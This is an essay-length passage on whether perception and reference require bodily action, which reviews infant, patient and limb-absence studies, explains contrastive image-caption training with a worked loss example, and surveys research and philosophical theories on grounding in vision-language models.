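Infants who can move around by themselves are better at finding hidden things. In one common test, an experimenter hides a toy in the same place several times and then hides it somewhere else, and young infants tend to keep searching in the old place. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* describes an experiment by Kermoian and Campos on infants who were all eight and a half months old. After a three-second delay, 76% of those with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling or using a wheeled walker searched in the new place, compared with 13% of those who had never moved around by themselves.

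Early crawlers may differ from late ones in other ways, so children who never crawl would be a better test. Type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys motor nerve cells in the spinal cord, appears between 6 and 18 months of age. Children who have it cannot crawl or walk, although most learn to sit at the usual age. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews three experiments with such children, none of whom had ever driven a motorized wheelchair.

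In one experiment, 12 children with the disease, aged 21 to 36 months, saw an object hidden under one of several cups on a tray. The experimenter turned the tray halfway around before letting them search, and they did as well as healthy children of the same age. In another, 14 children with the disease searched for an object that an experimenter had moved, out of sight, among three places. They did significantly better than the healthy group. The remaining experiment tested spatial words in French. The 12 children with the disease understood the words as well as healthy children did and used them more successfully, particularly the difficult prepositions "in front of" and "behind".

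These results are strong evidence against the claim that children need to move around to understand where things are. They do not show that children can understand where things are without acting, because these children looked around, reached for cups and talked. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest that the children use language to get adults to move things for them, which may give them the information that other children get by exploring. A child who says "behind the box" and watches an adult retrieve the ball has caused a change and seen the result, even though the adult moved the ball.

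Their other possible explanation is attention. On the first trial of the three-place search, the children with the disease took longer than the healthy children to begin reaching, but on the second trial they did not. Weak muscles would have slowed them both times, so they may have been studying the scene more carefully on the first trial. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière also warn that these children's brains may develop differently from usual, so other people may not be able to gain spatial understanding in the same way.

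People with limited movement may even have a good sense of what movement involves. In *The Impact of Limited Previous Motor Experience on Action Possibility Judgments*, people with spinal muscular atrophy predicted how long various movements would take. The predicted times rose with the difficulty of the movement at about the same rate as those of people without the disease. Research on other disabilities is less encouraging but harder to interpret. *Spatial Cognition in Children With Physical Disability* notes a link between motor ability and spatial skills and includes evidence from people with cerebral palsy. But cerebral palsy results from an early brain lesion, which could impair spatial thinking directly.

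### Recognizing actions one cannot perform

According to motor simulation theories, people who watch someone play the guitar unconsciously and covertly imitate the player's movements, and visual analysis alone would not be enough to recognize the action efficiently. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes some of the evidence that made simulation seem plausible. People take longer to judge whether a picture shows a left or a right hand if it would be hard to put their own hand in that position.

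Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested these theories with people born without upper limbs, who have never made the arm and hand movements they see others make. If recognition depended on simulating those movements, these people should recognize them poorly. A later paper, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, summarizes several such studies. People born without hands recognized hand actions as accurately and as fast as other people, and showed the same biases. The paper's own experiments found participants who recognized facial expressions efficiently despite facial paralysis from birth.

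Motor simulation may still help when a display is hard to read. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* describes two tests with five people born without upper limbs. In one, they watched video clips of an actress miming familiar actions, such as cutting with scissors, and the researchers counted how many frames each viewer needed to recognize the action. In the other, they watched animations in which a few dots marked the main joints of a moving body, a format they had never seen. According to the paper, simulation supplements visual recognition in such difficult conditions, but a visual system can recognize ordinary actions without it.

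These studies refute a narrower claim than the one enactivists make. A person born without arms still walks, turns and looks around, and so knows a lot about how movement changes a view. O'Regan and Noë never said that seeing a guitarist requires being able to play the guitar. The studies do show that someone can perceive a kind of movement without having made it. So the fact that a network has never kicked anything is not, by itself, a reason to deny that it could represent a kick.

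### Is action a cause of perception or part of it?

Noë's central claim is that exercising sensorimotor skills is part of perceptual experience. The carousel would not have established this even if it had shown that kittens must walk to see depth. The philosophers Ned Block, Prinz and Kenneth Aizawa all object that action may help cause perception without being part of it. Aizawa's *Understanding the Embodiment of Perception* (2007) contrasts this causal hypothesis with Noë's constitutive hypothesis.

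Prinz illustrates the difference between a cause and a component with a lamp that comes on only when something moves. The movement is not part of the light. He makes the same point with the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes the sound a listener hears, yet nobody infers that hearing requires visual skill. A kitten also needs food to develop depth perception, but food is not a component of seeing.

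Noë's evidence for the constitutive hypothesis includes the experiential blindness of people like K, who wore prism glasses. Aizawa replies that such people still recognize objects, so they are perceiving. He adds that newly treated cataract patients fit the causal hypothesis equally well, because their skills may not yet have the right causal connections to their eyes. *Experiential blindness revisited* (2010) accepts that such objections reveal limits in Noë's theory, but argues that perception and action are still strongly interdependent. That may be right, but a causal theorist would also expect them to be interdependent.

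Paralysis offers a more direct test. Neuromuscular blocking drugs stop the signals from nerves to muscles but do not put the patient to sleep. Aizawa argues that people who are awake under such a drug perceive their surroundings without exercising any sensorimotor skill. The research he draws on includes a 1993 study by Topulos, Lansing and Banzett of complete blockade in awake people. In a later article, *Is perceiving bodily action?* (2019), he cites that study and calls the paralysis research a strong challenge to the idea that perceiving is a bodily action. He also denies that research on eye movements supports the idea.

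Noë's reply about paralysis, that people keep their practical knowledge after losing the ability to move, applies here too. If a person can exercise a skill by drawing on that knowledge while keeping still, the paralyzed patient is exercising one. This protects Noë's claim that perception requires practical knowledge, but it is hard to reconcile with his further claim that perception is "a kind of skillful activity on the part of the animal as a whole". In a completely paralyzed patient, most of the animal is doing nothing, and the knowledge is presumably in the brain, where Noë's opponents already located perception.

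Under blockade, the brain can still plan movements and send out commands, so an enactivist could say that this internal activity is what matters for perception. Prinz objects that people still perceive after losing motor cortex to Lou Gehrig's disease, after damage to frontal areas thought to contain mirror neurons, and after damage to parietal areas that control action. He overstates the parietal case, since damage there often leaves patients unaware of one side of the space around them. Each condition also spares other motor systems. But the evidence makes it unlikely that any single motor ability is part of all perception.

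Prinz also questions the link between shape and self-movement. A viewer who sits still while a coin turns sees it from many angles, and Prinz argues that the visual system could learn the coin's shape from this without help from the motor system. James Gibson, the founder of ecological psychology, held a similar view about moving observers. He thought voluntary head movements might direct attention, but that passive ones should be enough to reveal the stable patterns in what an observer sees.

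### What carries over to AI systems

For an AI system, it matters whether action is a cause of perceptual skill or part of perceiving itself. If action is only a cause, something else, such as a large body of recorded video, might produce the same skill in a different kind of learner. But if action is part of perceiving anything at all, no amount of video can replace it. The embodiment critics therefore need the claim that action is part of perceiving, which these experiments support least. They also need that claim to cover machines. Prinz asks whether Noë's "must" applies only to human beings or to every naturally evolved creature, and even the wider reading would leave machines out.

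The carried kittens are a poor guide to what a video-trained model would lack. They failed to step and reach correctly, and a model that only predicts frames does neither. Their leg movements also bore no relation to what they saw, which may have taught them something false, whereas a passive model has no motor signals to mislead it. If Walk and colleagues are right, boredom may also have held the kittens back, but a training procedure corrects the network on every clip it processes, even the dull ones.

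People who perceive without moving much are also poor stand-ins for a model that never acts. Their visual systems evolved in animals that moved, and some of what other learners get from exploring may be built into those systems. The paralyzed patients had moved for years before they received the drug. The toddlers with muscular atrophy moved their eyes, heads and hands. Even the carried kittens could move their eyes, and Hein later proposed that eye movements might be the innate link on which all visually guided movement depends. If so, those kittens could still perform the most important kind of action, and a fair comparison with a passive network would need an animal that had never moved its eyes.

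## What does a model learn from images paired with words?

A vision-language model that learns from a fixed collection of captioned images has never acted, unlike the animals and people in those experiments. This makes it a cleaner test of what perception can provide without action, as long as we know what its training rewards.

### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. It has two neural networks called encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Jones and colleagues explain that the two encoders learn together through contrastive training, which compares matching pairs of image and text with mismatched ones.

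Suppose a small training batch contains three photographs, of a dog, a horse and a bus, each with its caption. The encoders produce a vector for each photograph and each caption. The training procedure calculates the cosine similarity between every image vector and every caption vector, which gives nine numbers. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Three of the nine numbers are for a photograph and its own caption, and training should make these large compared with the other six.

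The nine numbers form a table with a row for each photograph. In this example, the dog photograph has a similarity of 0.3 with the dog caption, 0.2 with the horse caption and 0.1 with the bus caption. The procedure divides each similarity by the temperature, here 0.1, and raises e to the power of the result. It then divides each of the three resulting values by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1.

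| Caption | Similarity | Divided by 0.1 | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.3 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 |
| Horse | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| Bus | 0.1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |

The loss, which measures the error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the right caption. For this row it is about 0.41. It would be 0 if the model were certain of the right caption, and 1.10 if the model treated all three captions as equally likely. A low temperature magnifies small differences in similarity. At a temperature of 1, the same three similarities would give the dog caption a probability of only 0.37.

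The procedure does the same for the columns, where the model has to match each caption to its photograph. If the dog caption has similarities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 with the three photographs, the dog photograph gets a probability of 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. Averaging the losses over all rows and columns gives the symmetric cross-entropy loss, and training changes both encoders to reduce it. The more similar a wrong caption is to the photograph, the harder training pushes that similarity down. In the dog photograph's row, it pushes down the similarity with the horse caption about 2.7 times as hard as the similarity with the bus caption.

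This loss rewards only information that helps match images with texts. If most of the dogs in the data are on beaches, sand may be as useful a clue as the dog. If captions rarely mention which way a dog is facing, the encoders can discard that information with little effect on the loss.

An experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that what a model learns from images paired with words can be selective. They tested ImageBind, whose image and text encoders came from CLIP-style training, on sentences that imply how an object looks or sounds without stating it. For example, an eagle in the sky has its wings spread, whereas an eagle in a nest has them folded. ImageBind gave each sentence a vector closer to the picture with the right shape. It did the same for color, as with coffee with or without milk. It showed no reliable preference for the right orientation, for the right apparent size of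 a bottle seen from near or far, or for the right loudness of a baby crying in the next crib or down the hall.

Apparent size and loudness depend on where the perceiver is, as an enactivist might point out. But captions seldom give the camera's distance, so the training objective could explain the failure without any appeal to action. The tests were also small, and the one for orientation had only 24 sets of sentences and pictures.

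### One child's view

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, applied contrastive training to data much closer to a child's experience than 400 million captioned images. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on the head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period. The recordings supplied 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, and the network learned to match each utterance with frames from the same moment.

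To test the network, Vong and colleagues gave it a word such as "ball" and four images, and took its answer to be the image whose vector was most similar to the word's. It chose correctly 61.6% of the time on 22 concepts from the child's surroundings, compared with 25% by chance. CLIP, which was trained on far more data, scored 66.7% on the same test. A network trained with the utterances shuffled, so that they no longer matched the frames, scored 26.7%, so the words and images had to occur together for the network to learn which matched.

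The network did less well with unfamiliar pictures. It scored 34.7% on photographs of 64 kinds of object, each shown alone against a white background. CLIP, which had trained on pictures of this sort, scored 99.4%. Still, the network scored above chance on 58 of the 64 kinds, which is hard to explain if it had only memorized scenes from the child's home.

One of the network's mistakes shows what a passive learner can miss. It associated "hand" with sand because adults mostly said "hand" when the child was playing with sand. A child has other evidence, because her hand moves when she wants it to, unlike the sand. More varied recordings, with people talking about hands at the table or in the bath, would also break the association without the network having to act.

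Although the network never moved the camera, the child did, and Vong and colleagues say that the network's success rests partly on the child's actions, attention and social engagement. A child who wants a ball turns toward it, which brings the ball into the middle of the frame. Adults tend to talk about what a child is attending to, so the ball is often in view when they say "ball". A network might have learned much less if a camera fixed to the living-room ceiling had recorded the same 61 hours.

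Embodiment critics can fairly say that the data already contained the results of someone's sensorimotor loop. The same is true of photographs on the web, since a photographer chose where to point the camera. So an active creature may be needed to collect good data. But Premise 2 of the argument against AI risk makes the stronger claim that the system with the grounded representations must itself have been in a loop. Here, one creature explored and a different system learned from the resulting data.

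The study also covers only a small part of language. The network learned from separate still frames, which probably made verbs harder to learn, and from transcripts already divided into words. Vong and colleagues did not examine how words relate to beliefs or intentions.

### How a language model takes in an image

CLIP can match a picture with a sentence, but it can't write sentences. To build a system that answers questions about pictures, developers usually join an image encoder to a language model with a component called a connector (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025, *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*).

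The image encoder, often trained in the style of CLIP, divides the picture into a grid of square patches and produces a vector for each one. A picture 336 pixels square, cut into patches 14 pixels square, yields 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 vectors. The connector, often a single linear transformation, converts these into vectors that the language model can process like those for words. The language model then receives the image vectors and the user's question as one sequence and predicts an answer piece by piece. Some designs instead bring in the image through layers added inside the language model.

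In many of these systems, the language model learns from text before it receives any image. Pezzulo and colleagues contrast this order with a child's. Because the model has already learned that bananas are usually yellow and that dogs chase balls, it could give sensible answers while making little use of the 576 vectors.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for the mechanism that links a scene to a word. They began with text alone, using transcripts of adults and children talking, with notes on what was happening around them. They gave each word two unrelated codes, one for its use in the notes and one for its use in speech, so the network had no built-in clue that "book" in a note was related to "book" in speech. It had to learn the connection by predicting the next word.

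In a typical test, the network receives a note that a child asked for a new book, followed by the child's words "I love this", and has to predict the next word. In the control condition, the note mentions a toy instead. Wu and colleagues did this with 100 nouns and measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right word. The matching note lowered surprisal, and the effect grew during training. At first, the effect was largest for words whose two codes often occurred together. Later this relationship weakened while the effect kept growing, so counting how often the codes occur together cannot fully explain it.

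They traced the effect to certain attention heads, the components of a Transformer that carry information from one position in a sequence to another. The heads they call aggregate heads, mostly in the middle layers, carried information from "book" in the note to the position just before the missing word. Switching these heads off raised surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, so the probability of the right word roughly halved. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left surprisal at 4.76.

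Wu and colleagues found the behavioral effect in Transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer architecture, but not in one-directional LSTMs. An LSTM is an older kind of network that compresses what it has read into a running state and can't go back to retrieve a particular item. The LSTMs learned which codes tended to occur together but hardly used this to predict words. So besides paired data, a network needs the ability to retrieve the relevant part of the scene.

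The text experiment explains how a network can connect one input with another, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can be read as a study of symbol binding, the way symbols connect with one another. It does little to answer Searle or Harnad, because a human transcriber had already interpreted the scene and written down "book". The connection between that note and the book itself depended on the transcriber, so a version with photographs matters more here.

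### What pictures add to a concept

A person's concept of a flower includes how pleasant flowers are, what they look and smell like, and what people do with them. Text might supply some of this, and images might supply more. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four language models to rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Seven scales were non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six concerned the senses, including sensations from inside the body, and five concerned movements of particular body parts.

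People disagree in their ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that the model fell short in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, which newer systems have long since overtaken, so the exact counts matter less than the order of the three types of scale.

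GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. Xu and colleagues found that the image-trained models improved most over the text-only ones on scales that people's ratings link closely to vision, such as how easy something is to imagine. The strength of a scale's link to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% in Gemini's over PaLM.

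That pattern fits the idea that pictures supply visual knowledge, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways, and Xu and colleagues say that the effect of visual training is hard to isolate. Some of their results suggest that something else also contributed. GPT-3.5 fell 2.79 standard deviations below the human level of agreement on taste, while GPT-4 fell only 0.05 below it. Pictures are an unlikely source of that improvement, because taste has almost no connection with vision in people's ratings. Gemini was also trained on images, and it fell short of human agreement on all 11 sensory and motor scales.

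Embodiment critics would expect the weak motor results. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, but also that people may write about movement less. The second explanation has some support. GPT-4 has no body, but its ratings of how much people use their hands and arms with various things agreed with individual people's ratings slightly better than those people's ratings agreed with one another.

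These ratings measure how people experience things, so a model can score well by learning about people. A poor score also doesn't show that a model's states aren't about flowers. Someone born without a sense of smell might give odd answers about how flowers smell and still mean flowers by the word.

Comparing a vision-language model with the text-only model it was built from is a fairer way to isolate the effect of images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses. The questions include which fruit has the roughest skin, what shape results from folding a rectangle in half, and whether a person's elbows are above their hips in a certain posture. Across four pairs, the vision-language models scored on average only 2.32 percentage points higher than their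 text-only counterparts. The best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.04%, compared with 86% for people. Nearly all the models did worse on visual questions than on questions about the other senses, even though one might expect visual training to help most with vision.

In another task from the same study, Yang and colleagues tested whether a model's vector for a sensory adjective such as "small" was closer to that of a synonym such as "little" than to that of an opposite such as "big". Vision-language models again did about as well as their text-only counterparts, or worse. But CLIP, which had learned its word vectors from captioned images from the beginning, scored highest on visual adjectives, at 75.37%. The best text-only model, BERT, scored 70.44% on these, though it did better than CLIP on non-visual ones. Images may influence word meanings more when a network learns both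 together than when developers add an image encoder to a finished language model, but one comparison between models with very different training can't establish that.

*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) found a much larger effect. It compared two of Meta's Llama text models with vision models built on top of them, again using questions without pictures. The smaller vision model answered 77.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for its text-only partner. For the larger pair, the scores were 85.5% and 78.8%. The gap was widest for questions made up of concrete words like "apple" and narrower for those with more abstract words. The vision models' ratings of word concreteness were also closer to people's.

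The two studies don't contradict each other outright, because they tested different things. Knowing what apples look like helps with many everyday questions but not with predicting the result of folding a rectangle, which few captions describe. Even so, a gain of nearly ten points on questions without pictures is large, and the vision models did better at every level of concreteness. They were also bigger and had received additional training, which could explain a general improvement. But their advantage grew with concreteness, which is better evidence for an effect of images, and that effect is probably real but modest.

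Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, added action to the comparison. They trained a network to make a simulated agent follow instructions such as "go to the red ball" in a grid of colored balls, boxes and keys. The network began with no knowledge of language, so the vectors it formed for the instructions reflected only what the agent had to do. For each of the 108 instructions, Milano and Nolfi then found the 15 others with the most similar vectors. About 70% of these neighbors were the same in the action network as in three text-only language models. The overlap was 66% with a vision-language model called BLIP, 31% with CLIP and 13% with random vectors.

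The language models, trained on text, and the agent, trained by acting, appear to organize the instructions similarly, but the similarity may be coarse. Their overlap was only about 5% for the single nearest neighbor, about 25% for the nearest 5, and about 47% for the nearest 10. We would expect an overlap that grows this steadily if both networks sorted the instructions into the same broad groups of about twenty but agreed on nothing within each group. Grouping by verb phrase alone would produce groups of nearly that size, since the instructions combine six verb phrases with three objects and six colors.

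The action network was also less active than the comparison suggests, because it never chose an action or received the consequences during training. It learned to copy recorded demonstrations by a program that could already carry out the instructions. It is more like the sensorigraph network, which has records of other people's kicks, than a child with a ball. Milano and Nolfi interpret the overlap as shared organization, not as identical grounding or understanding.

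### Do models use the image at all?

The ratings and questions in these comparisons came without pictures, so they show what a model retains from training on images, but not whether it uses a picture it is given. Critics suspect that such models often answer from the statistics of text. Asked for the color of a banana in a photograph, a model can say "yellow" without using the photograph, and it will usually be right.

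Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit report earlier findings that vision-language models describe things that aren't in the picture because they rely too heavily on expectations from language. The picture's influence also weakens as an answer gets longer, so the end of a long description is more likely to be invented than the beginning. They cite some research that found it helpful to train a model to mark where objects are in an image, but a later study found that this did not cause models to invent fewer objects.

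To test whether a model uses an image, researchers can change the image while keeping the words the same. If the answer to the banana question stays "yellow" after someone recolors the banana blue, the model wasn't using the color in the image. Wu and colleagues made this kind of change in the photographic version of their experiment. They trained Transformers on conversations about photographs, with image vectors from an encoder that had never learned from text. They used an image generator to paint over the object in question, leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. The right word became harder for the models to predict, though the difference was somewhat smaller than in the text version.

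They also found attention heads that drew mainly on the patches containing the object. Switching these heads off raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off the same number of random heads raised it to 8.11. This is direct evidence that training on word prediction alone can teach a network to use the relevant part of a picture, so the strongest form of the critics' suspicion is wrong. But it isn't evidence that the network used pictures well. Even with every head working, the network typically gave the right word a probability of less than half a percent.

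The result is also hard to extend to full-scale systems. In LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model from 2023, Wu and colleagues found many heads that seemed to behave the same way, but they did not switch them off systematically. LLaVA's image vectors come from CLIP, so they already carry information from captions, and information about an object may be in patches elsewhere in the picture. Experiments on a small network and a three-year-old model can't establish how often the leading models of 2026 fall back on text.

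Whether a model can use an image matters more to the dispute about grounding than whether it always does. People who can see bananas also sometimes say "yellow" from habit, without looking at the one in front of them. If painting over an object in an image changes a model's prediction, at least one of the model's internal states depends on what the camera recorded. Whether that state refers to the object depends on what reference requires.

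## Is correlation with objects enough to refer to them?

Philosophers of mind disagree about what an internal state needs, besides depending on what a camera recorded, to refer to the object in view. Their theories are easiest to compare using one example. A camera in a kitchen sends pictures to a network, and one of the network's internal states, the cup state, becomes active when a cup is in view.

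### Two problems for correlation

The simplest proposal is that the cup state is about cups because it carries information about them. Fred Dretske developed this idea into a theory in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), and theories that build on it are called informational theories of content. In his definition, a signal carries the information that there is a cup if the probability of a cup is 1 given the signal and lower without it. This can be true without anyone interpreting the signal, so the theory appeals to people who want to explain meaning without an outside interpreter.

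Suppose the camera takes 1,000 pictures. Of these, 50 show a real cup, and 5 others show only a life-size photograph of a cup on a wall calendar. The cup state becomes active for all 55 and for no others. When the state is active, the probability that there is a cup is 50 in 55, or about 0.91. Because that is less than 1, the state does not carry the information that there is a cup, by Dretske's definition. It does carry the information that there is a cup or a photograph of a cup, because the probability of that is 1.

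This is the problem of error. If the state means "cup or photograph of a cup", it is correct when the calendar activates it. But if we keep adding whatever else activates the state to its meaning, it can never be wrong, and a state that can never be wrong does not represent anything as being a certain way.

It doesn't help much to relax the definition so that a state only has to raise the probability of what it represents. The cup state raises the probability of a cup from 0.05 to 0.91, and the probability of a photograph of a cup from 0.005 to 0.09. Both rise by a factor of about 18, so the state would represent both. We could say that the state represents whichever is more likely, which is the cup in this case. But then the same state would represent photographs if someone moved the camera to a poster shop.

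It is also unclear which link in the causal chain the state represents. The cup reflects light, a sensor turns the light into pixel values, and the pixel values activate the state. Since cups affect the network only through pixels, the state correlates with certain pixel patterns at least as well as with cups. An embodiment critic can therefore accept that the network has representations but argue that they are all about pixels.

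Dretske first answered the problem of error by arguing that learning fixes a state's content. While a teacher corrects the network, only real cups activate the cup state, so it carries the information that there is a cup. The state keeps that content after the lessons end, so if the calendar then activates it, that activation is an error. Jerry Fodor objected that the calendar would have activated the state during the lessons too, if anyone had hung it up. The state had always correlated with cups or photographs of cups, but the teacher had never shown the network a photograph.

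Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gave functions a larger role. On this account, when a learner recruits an internal state to control a movement because the state indicates something, the state acquires the function of indicating it. The state can then fail to perform that function.

### What the state is for

Teleosemantic theories derive content from function. On the dominant account of function, as Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, a trait's function is what earlier instances of the trait did that explains why it still exists. The heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by doing so, and a heart that has stopped still has that function. Learning can also create functions, since it keeps some states and discards others.

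Certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because they were selected for their connection with real edges. In Kanizsa's triangle, an illusion in which people see the sides of a triangle that nobody drew, these neurons respond as if there were edges. On a teleosemantic theory, this response is a misrepresentation. How often a state is right doesn't determine what it is about. As Coelho Mollo and Millière note, an animal may be better off with many false alarms about predators than with one fatal miss. Its predator state could be wrong most of the time and still be about predators.

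So if training kept the cup state because it correlated with real cups, the calendar activates it in error. But whether training kept it for that reason depends on what was rewarded. Drawings of cups on the web often have the caption "cup", and a network trained to match images with captions is rewarded as much for responding to a drawing as to a photograph. Such training doesn't favor a cup state that excludes drawings, so it is not a mistake when a drawing activates it.

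For a network that learns from photographs, the equivalent of the calendar is a picture made without a cup present, such as an AI-generated image of a cup or a photograph of a poster of one. An ordinary photograph of a cup is not in itself an error, because light from a real cup made it, and the cup state may be accurate about what was in front of the photographer.

### Cups or pixels

A state's function alone doesn't settle which link in the causal chain it represents, because a state whose function is to track cups must also track pixels to do so. One way to choose is to look for perceptual constancy, the ability to respond in the same way to an object's own size, shape or color while its image varies.

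Suppose a cup 10 centimeters tall fills 200 rows of pixels from 1 meter away, 100 rows from 2 meters, and 50 rows from 4 meters. If the cup state stays active at all three distances, it carries information about the cup but not about which of these images the sensor received. Dretske used constancy in this way in his 1981 book.

Lighting is a more dramatic example. Suppose a white cup in the shade reflects 80% of the light that hits it, and a dark gray cup in the sun reflects 10% of light that is 100 times as strong. The gray cup then sends the camera 12.5 times as much light as the white one. A system that still classifies the shaded cup as white must be responding to something other than the brightness of the cup's pixels.

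In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge uses constancy to distinguish perception from mere sensitivity. A plant may grow toward a lamp, but the intensity of the light on its leaves is enough to explain this. If a system has constancies, we can't explain what it does without mentioning the objects it perceives. Burge doesn't offer this as a way to derive content from correlation. He also rejects the teleosemantic account of error, because being useful and being accurate are different kinds of success. An animal that flees from every rustle may be doing exactly what its survival requires, even if there is usually no predator.

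A skeptic can still say that the cup state represents the whole collection of pixel patterns that activate it. These patterns have little in common as pixels, and we group them because cups tend to produce them. The collection includes every pattern that activates the state, even the one from the calendar, so on this interpretation the state is never wrong. This brings back the problem of error, which is a good reason to reject the pixel interpretation for any state that can clearly be wrong.

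A network can also achieve constancy by discarding size altogether, so that it responds the same way to large and small images of cups. A toy cup 5 centimeters tall, seen from 1 meter, fills the same 100 rows as the ordinary cup seen from 2 meters. To tell them apart, a network has to combine the height of the image with some clue to distance, such as the table they stand on. A network that does this tracks the cup's size as distinct from the image's, which is much better evidence than constancy alone that its states concern objects.

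### What the state is used to do

Some philosophers think that what a state represents depends on how a system uses it rather than on what causes it. In *Biosemantics* (1989), Ruth Millikan argues that a state represents whatever condition has to hold for its consumers, the mechanisms or creatures that use it, to perform their function in the normal way.

Suppose the kitchen network is connected to a robot arm that reaches out and grips whenever the cup state is active. If the calendar activates the state, the fingers close on paper. If a camera fault produces the right pixels with nothing in view, they close on air. The arm does its job only if there is a cup, so the state is about cups. This argument answers both problems, and it is the best philosophical support that embodiment critics have.

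But Millikan's consumers don't have to be in the same body as the state. When a honeybee dances, other bees use the dance to fly to nectar. A blind person might likewise use the network's captions to find a cup. If developers keep the versions of the network that help people find cups, then users' attempts to pick up cups test the network as the robot arm's attempts did. The network's state would be about cups because of its users' actions.

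Success semantics, which J. T. Whyte defended in a 1990 article of that name, applies a similar idea to beliefs. On this view, a belief is true when the actions that it and a desire would together cause would fulfill that desire, whatever that desire is. Someone who wants a cup and believes there is one on the shelf will reach for the shelf, and will get a cup only if the belief is true. The reach could also fail because the shelf is behind glass, so the definition works only if the person's other relevant beliefs are true. It also works only if we can already say what would fulfill a desire, which is hard to say for a network that may not have any.

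Whyte's theory concerns what a belief would cause, so it does not require the believer to have acted already. A person who has never reached for a cup can still have beliefs about cups. A network whose cup state feeds only into a caption fits the theory poorly because nothing connects that state to anything that would get it a cup.

Gareth Evans connects reference to action through the way we perceive space. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he argues that hearing a sound as coming from the left is partly a matter of being ready to turn or point that way, without having to calculate the direction first. He holds that thinking "that cup" about a cup in view normally requires being able to locate it in what he calls egocentric space, where things are to the left or within reach.

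A network trained on a photograph archive has nothing like this. One picture comes from a kitchen in Lima and the next from a shop in Oslo, and the network has no body to turn, so a cup on the left of the frame is not on the network's left. But Evans's requirement applies only to thoughts about a particular thing that the thinker perceives. People can think about cups in general, or about the cup Socrates drank from, without being able to point to either. So even if Evans is right, a network that can't think "that cup" might still represent cups.

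Some evidence also suggests that recognizing a thing and acting on it are separate abilities. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale studied a woman, known as D.F., who had brain damage from carbon monoxide. She could not report the angle of a slot, but she could post a card through it accurately. Other people, with damage to the parietal lobe, reach inaccurately for objects they can recognize. These cases make it harder to hold that a visual state gets its content only from the movements it guides. They don't refute Evans, who never said that thinking about a cup requires reaching for it accurately.

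### Learning history in place of a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply teleosemantic theories to AI systems. In the abstract of their published paper, they give two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. In the body, they add that the system must use the state because of the information it carries. For strong claims of grounding, Quigley and Maynard similarly require mechanisms that the system acquired through learning or evolution.

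The information condition is easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can refer to it because other people have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained on text is connected to objects in the same way, through what people have written about them. They add that images may give a model more direct access to some properties, such as shape, because a picture, unlike most words, resembles what it represents.

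The history condition is harder to meet. Their clearest example of meeting it is preference tuning, which usually follows a language model's first round of training. Judges compare pairs of answers, and if they prefer the more truthful ones, further training makes such answers more likely and keeps internal states that help the model describe the world correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a text-only model can refer to things in the world, so neither images nor a body is necessary.

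They also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can be enough in some domains. Othello-GPT is a network that learned to predict legal moves from written records of the board game Othello, with no information about the board or the rules. Researchers found internal states that encoded which player's pieces were on which squares. When the researchers altered the state for one square, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Training on prediction seems to have favored these states because tracking one board is more efficient than memorizing an enormous number of games. The same should be true of pictures, since one cup can appear in any number of images.

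The sensorigraph network, which learned to predict recordings of other people's sensations and movements, shows why the history condition matters. Its states would carry a huge amount of information about cups, but they would be about cups only if training kept them because they tracked cups. The motor commands in the recordings would affect whether the states were about cups only if those commands changed which states training kept.

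A state in such a network could have the function of tracking cups, even though tracking cups is useful only for predicting pixels. A critic might object that the network's function is to predict recordings and that tracking cups is only a means to that end, whereas in an animal the eye's response to light is a means of finding food. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for both levels by distinguishing a language model's immediate function, predicting the next piece of text, from further functions it may serve by doing so. A comparison with animals also suggests that a state can have content while being a means to something else. The state that guides a frog's tongue is about flies rather than tadpoles, even though everything natural selection has built in the frog ultimately serves reproduction.

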